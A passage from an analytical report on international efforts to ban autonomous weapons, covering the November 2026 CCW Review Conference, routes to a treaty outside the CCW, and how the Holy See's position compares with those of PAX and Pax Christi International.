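The other main objection is that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the worry that a less scrupulous enemy could exploit the limits a country places on its armed forces. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons because autonomy is clearly useful in war. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links that remote-controlled drones depend on, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the main reason they are moving towards more AI. An army that required human approval for every strike could lose the use of its drones to jamming while its enemy's kept working, and it would struggle to prove that the enemy had cheated.

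Campaigners point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon early. But states agreed to that ban before armies relied on such lasers, while the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

PAX's proposal limits what armies would have to give up to comply. They could still use autonomous weapons against vehicles or incoming missiles, provided the user could predict the effects and limit the weapon's operation, but they could not use weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots also argues that states which value international law should make a treaty even if others refuse, to protect the law's norms and the civilians who depend on them. This is a reason to make the treaty, but states outside it might not change their behaviour.

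### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in early September 2026 with a text that all 128 parties to the CCW accepted. According to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), the Dutch government welcomed it as a significant breakthrough. But Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty, described the text as heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

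The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The plan was to negotiate it by 2028, though about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two powers looked set to resist.

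Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The dispute was about the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). NGOs such as PAX attend as observers. The United States then proposed five years of discussions on voluntary guidelines.

Halfway through the week the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. In August the campaign had counted 130 countries in favour of a treaty, but at least two of those must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. Even by Jurist's description, the 98 states are a large majority, but this did not help them because the CCW decides by consensus.

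Løvold followed the changes to the proposal over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday afternoon they were discussing a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around two on Saturday morning the text still instructed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

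The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. This gives Russia and the United States two chances to block a treaty, first when the group must agree on the text and then when states decide on its legal form.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called it a significant step forward, but Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate".

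Earlier mandates partly support both views. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and Stop Killer Robots complained about that conference. The experts' task became a set of elements of an instrument in 2023 and the instrument itself in 2026. The wording has moved towards a treaty, but after five years states have not agreed to negotiate one.

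### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about limiting these weapons would have to do so elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots had prepared for this in August by telling governments that starting negotiations mattered more than where they were held.

One option is to use the convention without its consensus rule. According to the campaign, Article 8 lets any state propose a protocol in writing to the UN secretary-general, who then asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 parties, a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the CCW may attend. By September 2026 Human Rights Watch could cite 70 parties that supported moving to negotiations. That is more than the majority needed, but some of them may hesitate to support a formal proposal that Russia and the United States oppose.

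Alternatively, willing states could negotiate a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties. Both would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons at first, and the absence of major producers would matter more if their weapons gave them a large advantage in battle. But waiting for them to agree is also risky. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons.

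The compromise may also make it harder to leave the talks, because governments that are reluctant to act without the major powers can now argue for waiting until the talks end in 2028.

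## How their work relates to the Holy See's diplomacy

The Holy See asks for much the same treaty as PAX and Pax Christi International. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the others, with a moratorium while they negotiate. But it is a party to the CCW, argues mainly from human dignity and conscience, and does not investigate companies. Pax Christi International has long-standing ties to Rome and PAX has few, but there is little evidence that either organisation shaped the Holy See's position on these weapons.

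### The paper for the Review Conference

The Holy See set out its position in a working paper for the November 2026 conference. Its main demand, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, and a specific ban on any that target people or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the moratorium would begin immediately, and a binding treaty would then impose the ban and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

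The Holy See's main argument is that machines can only calculate, while moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of other people as persons, as Payne (2026) reports in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*. It also applies this argument to humanitarian law. In its view, telling a soldier from a civilian or weighing whether an attack is proportionate takes human virtues that machines lack, so better sensors would not make them fit to decide.

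Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission, address the objection that the result matters more than the virtue of whoever decides, and that a machine might follow the law more reliably than a frightened soldier. In their editorial for de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2021), a collection of essays and Holy See documents, they argue that people sometimes have to go beyond a rule to preserve its spirit, whereas a robot only has rules, including rules for inventing new ones. They also want to leave room in war for a soldier to feel an enemy's misery and show mercy. A machine that never broke the law could still kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

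The Holy See's other arguments concern how armies use AI. It warns that algorithms on opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it. According to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), it also argues that speed and efficiency should not decide irreversible actions, and that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken a person's judgement even under formal oversight. PAX and Privacy International make the same objection to decision-support systems. But as quoted by Catholic Culture, the moratorium the Holy See calls for covers only autonomous weapons.

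The paper probably came too late to affect the result. It is dated 19 November, and by that evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal for negotiations in square brackets.

Three weeks earlier, on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV had encouraged the same governments to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", as Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because people harmed by a machine could then find no human to hold responsible.

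Leo's call to "disarm" AI comes from *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal papal letter on Church teaching), published in May 2026. PCh24.pl explains disarming AI as accepting that people should hold back some technical capabilities, or limit them jointly, when they threaten human dignity and peace. It does not mean giving up the technology.

### How the position developed

The Holy See raised the subject in the CCW before the first expert talks. In November 2013, Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi told the parties that autonomous weapons and drones were distinct but had similar humanitarian implications (*Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, 2013). By 2018 the Holy See was asking for a ban. Catholic News Agency reported that Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič urged the parties to make a "courageous and enlightened decision" and prohibit the weapons, as they had prohibited others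 before.

Three years later, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reported that the Holy See was disappointed by how little progress the experts had made towards negotiations. That year the Holy See also proposed an international organisation to oversee the development of AI systems, an idea it repeated in the 2026 paper.

In New York on 22 May 2025, the Holy See supported a binding treaty that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons by 2026 (Holy See Mission, 2025). On 24 October it compared weapons without meaningful human control to landmines, which anyone can set off by accident (Holy See Mission, 2025). It also called for a moratorium in the meantime. The Vatican diplomat Daniel Pacho repeated that call in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva that includes all the nuclear powers, according to Crux's *Holy See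 renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

These earlier statements asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in general, while the 2026 paper would ban some and regulate the rest. The change may be smaller than it looks, depending on which weapons the Holy See had in mind. Abi Ghanem and Saldi wanted states to consider prohibiting machines that no human supervises in their programming, piloting or learning, but they did not oppose weapons that a person still supervises.

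In the same collection, Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur explains that someone could supervise a weapon without directing each attack by fixing the area where it operates, restricting what it may do and making it shut down automatically. These measures resemble PAX's proposed limits on area, duration and types of target. Lambert treats machines that learn or rewrite their own code as a separate category, which Abi Ghanem and Saldi find especially troubling. PAX's Roos Boer had a similar concern when she objected to the paragraph on real-time machine learning in the Geneva draft.

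### The Holy See compared with the two organisations

| | Holy See | PAX | Pax Christi International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the CCW | Party, with the same rights as a state | NGO, an observer without a vote | NGO, an observer without a vote |
| Whom its speakers answer to | The pope | PAX's director and supervisory board | The movement's elected leadership and member organisations |
| Main grounds | Dignity and conscience, supported by humanitarian law | Humanitarian law and evidence about weapons and companies, as well as dignity | Dignity and religious conviction |
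| Whom it addresses | States, and AI developers in general | States, companies and investors | Mainly states |
| What it asks for | A moratorium and a treaty with bans and rules | A treaty with bans and rules, and a wider moratorium on military AI | The campaign's treaty, with the same bans and rules |

#### Legal standing

In the CCW, the Holy See could block a decision or formally propose a protocol under Article 8, which neither PAX nor Pax Christi International can do. But it has few means of persuading Russia or the United States. It has no arms industry and no army that would use such weapons, so it has no military concessions to offer.

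Even a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) depends on the other parties for a chance to speak. For example, the annual meeting that set the conference dates for 2026 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The Holy See's standing would change if the talks moved to the UN General Assembly, where it is only an observer and cannot vote. It could, however, join a separate treaty, as it joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

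#### Whom the speakers answer to

The Holy See's diplomats represent the pope, so they can cite an encyclical as their government's position. A papal text does not have that authority for PAX, whose director answers to a board over which the Church has at most indirect influence. When Boer spoke for Stop Killer Robots in September 2025, she also had to represent a coalition with many secular members.

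Pax Christi International is closer to the Holy See than PAX is, but it does not speak for the Holy See. Its statements are not papal policy, even though a bishop serves as co-president, and the Holy See is free to reject its demands.

#### Conscience and evidence about weapons

The Holy See and PAX both appeal to dignity and humanitarian law, but they weigh them differently. A government can test a particular system against PAX's conditions for human control. The Holy See is more concerned with the person who decides. One part of its paper deals with "effective and self-aware human agency", which would be hard for an inspector to measure.

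The Holy See's moral argument does not depend on what current products can do, so better sensors would not weaken it. But it gives diplomats little help in deciding whether a particular loitering munition should fall under the ban. PAX's research on companies is more useful for that, though evidence about products cannot establish that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill.

Pax Christi International's argument is closer to the Holy See's than PAX's is. The 2023 interfaith appeal also rests on dignity, but it relies partly on the claim that machines will never be conscious. Abi Ghanem and Saldi instead stress that a machine can never be morally responsible, which matters more for deciding who must answer for an attack.

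#### States, companies and investors

The Holy See's paper addresses the CCW parties, but the pope speaks to a wider audience. In October he said that the future of AI depended on those who develop, deploy and regulate it. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, likewise interprets *Magnifica humanitas* as a call to AI builders and citizens as well as governments.

The Holy See seems never to have named a producer of autonomous weapons. Diplomacy may be one reason, since the Holy See has relations with many of the governments that own arms companies or buy from them. Criticising STM, for instance, would mean criticising a Turkish state-owned company. PAX, by contrast, has named dozens of producers and also appeals to investors. Pax Christi International has concentrated on governments and has published no comparable ranking of companies.

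#### Where the demands coincide

All three want a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and keep the others under human control. They also agreed on when to start negotiating. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots told governments they could begin negotiating from the text drafted by the expert group. The Holy See also took the group's final report as its starting point and argued that it was time to turn this work into a binding framework. The group had not committed to a binding instrument. A United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting describes its text as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

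PAX and the Holy See differ on the second part of the ban. PAX would prohibit weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, while the Holy See would prohibit those likely to cause accidental casualties. The Holy See's wording could be stricter than existing humanitarian law, which allows some accidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. A state might therefore accept PAX's test but reject the Holy See's.

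Neither version fully settles how to treat an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks. PAX would allow attacks on vehicles if a person kept enough control, but tanks usually have people inside. Their deaths would hardly be accidental, so the Holy See's second test might not apply. It would then matter whether a weapon that searches for tanks also "targets human beings".

The Holy See wants a moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons. PAX and Privacy International want one that also covers decision-support software. A government that accepted only the Holy See's moratorium could keep using AI to propose targets to its officers.

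### Ties to Rome

Pax Christi International is tied to Rome through papal recognition and the bishops in its leadership. PAX is connected through its two parent organisations. These ties explain why PAX, Pax Christi International and the Holy See share some language about human dignity, but they are not evidence of coordinated policy on autonomous weapons.

The clearest known example of someone from the movement asking the Church to get involved in this debate is Tony D'Costa of Pax Christi Ireland, who appealed early on for it to be present at the talks. His appeal is not evidence that the Holy See took part because of him. The Holy See was already a party to the CCW, and Archbishop Tomasi raised autonomous weapons there six months before the first expert meeting.

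The organisations and the Holy See also circulate some of the same material. Stop Killer Robots hosts the collection that includes Abi Ghanem and Saldi's editorial. Pax Christi USA's *Holy See issues new statement at the second PrepCom* (July 2024) reproduced a speech on nuclear weapons by Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva. Reposting a text shows interest in it, but does not show that the two sides planned the reposting together.

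The shared vocabulary is weak evidence too. The Holy See used the campaign's phrase "meaningful human control" in both of its 2025 statements in New York, but many governments were using it by then. In August 2024 the Holy See had spoken of "proper human control" and praised Austria's Vienna conference on regulating autonomous weapons. Its diplomats could have adopted the campaign's phrase from other governments.

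There seems to be no public record of a joint event on autonomous weapons by the Holy See and PAX or Pax Christi International, in Geneva or Rome. No known draft or letter shows that either organisation contributed to the 2026 paper. Private contacts are quite possible, since the Holy See's diplomats and the movement's representatives work in the same city.

### The dispute over just war

Pax Christi International has worked with the Vatican much more visibly on nonviolence than on autonomous weapons, and in that work it has challenged Church teaching. In April 2016 it held a conference in Rome with the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, then a Vatican department. About 80 people attended, and their final appeal rejected the idea of a "just war". It asked the Church to stop using or teaching just war theory, which holds that a war can be morally right under strict conditions, such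 as a just cause and the failure of peaceful means. It also asked Pope Francis for an encyclical on nonviolence and just peace.

Francis gave them part of what they wanted. He devoted his January 2017 World Day of Peace message to nonviolence as a style of politics, but he did not write the encyclical or withdraw the teaching on legitimate defence. In his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, he wrote that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

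Leo has since gone further. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* reports that in *Magnifica humanitas* he questioned whether the just war framework remains valid in modern warfare. In November 2026, during the week of the Geneva conference, Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana. Leo's position is close to what the Rome conference had requested, but his reasons could have come from Francis or recent wars as easily as from Pax Christi.

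The dispute has little direct bearing on the case for a treaty. Humanitarian law applies to both sides, whether or not either had a just reason to fight. People who think every war is wrong can still want armies to spare civilians, and accepting a war of self-defence doesn't require accepting every weapon used in it. The Holy See kept the two questions apart in its 2026 paper, which InfoVaticana says did not discuss whether armed defence is legitimate.

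The Holy See was already pursuing both questions separately in 2016. On 7 April, it submitted a paper in favour of prohibiting autonomous weapons to the expert meeting in Geneva. Archbishop Jurkovič addressed that meeting on 11 April, the day the Rome conference opened.

The dispute could still affect how governments receive the argument. A defence ministry may suspect that a movement which rejects just war would oppose any new weapon, however well a person controlled it. PAX can answer that suspicion better with its detailed conditions for acceptable use than with an appeal to nonviolence, because the conditions set out which autonomous weapons an army could keep.
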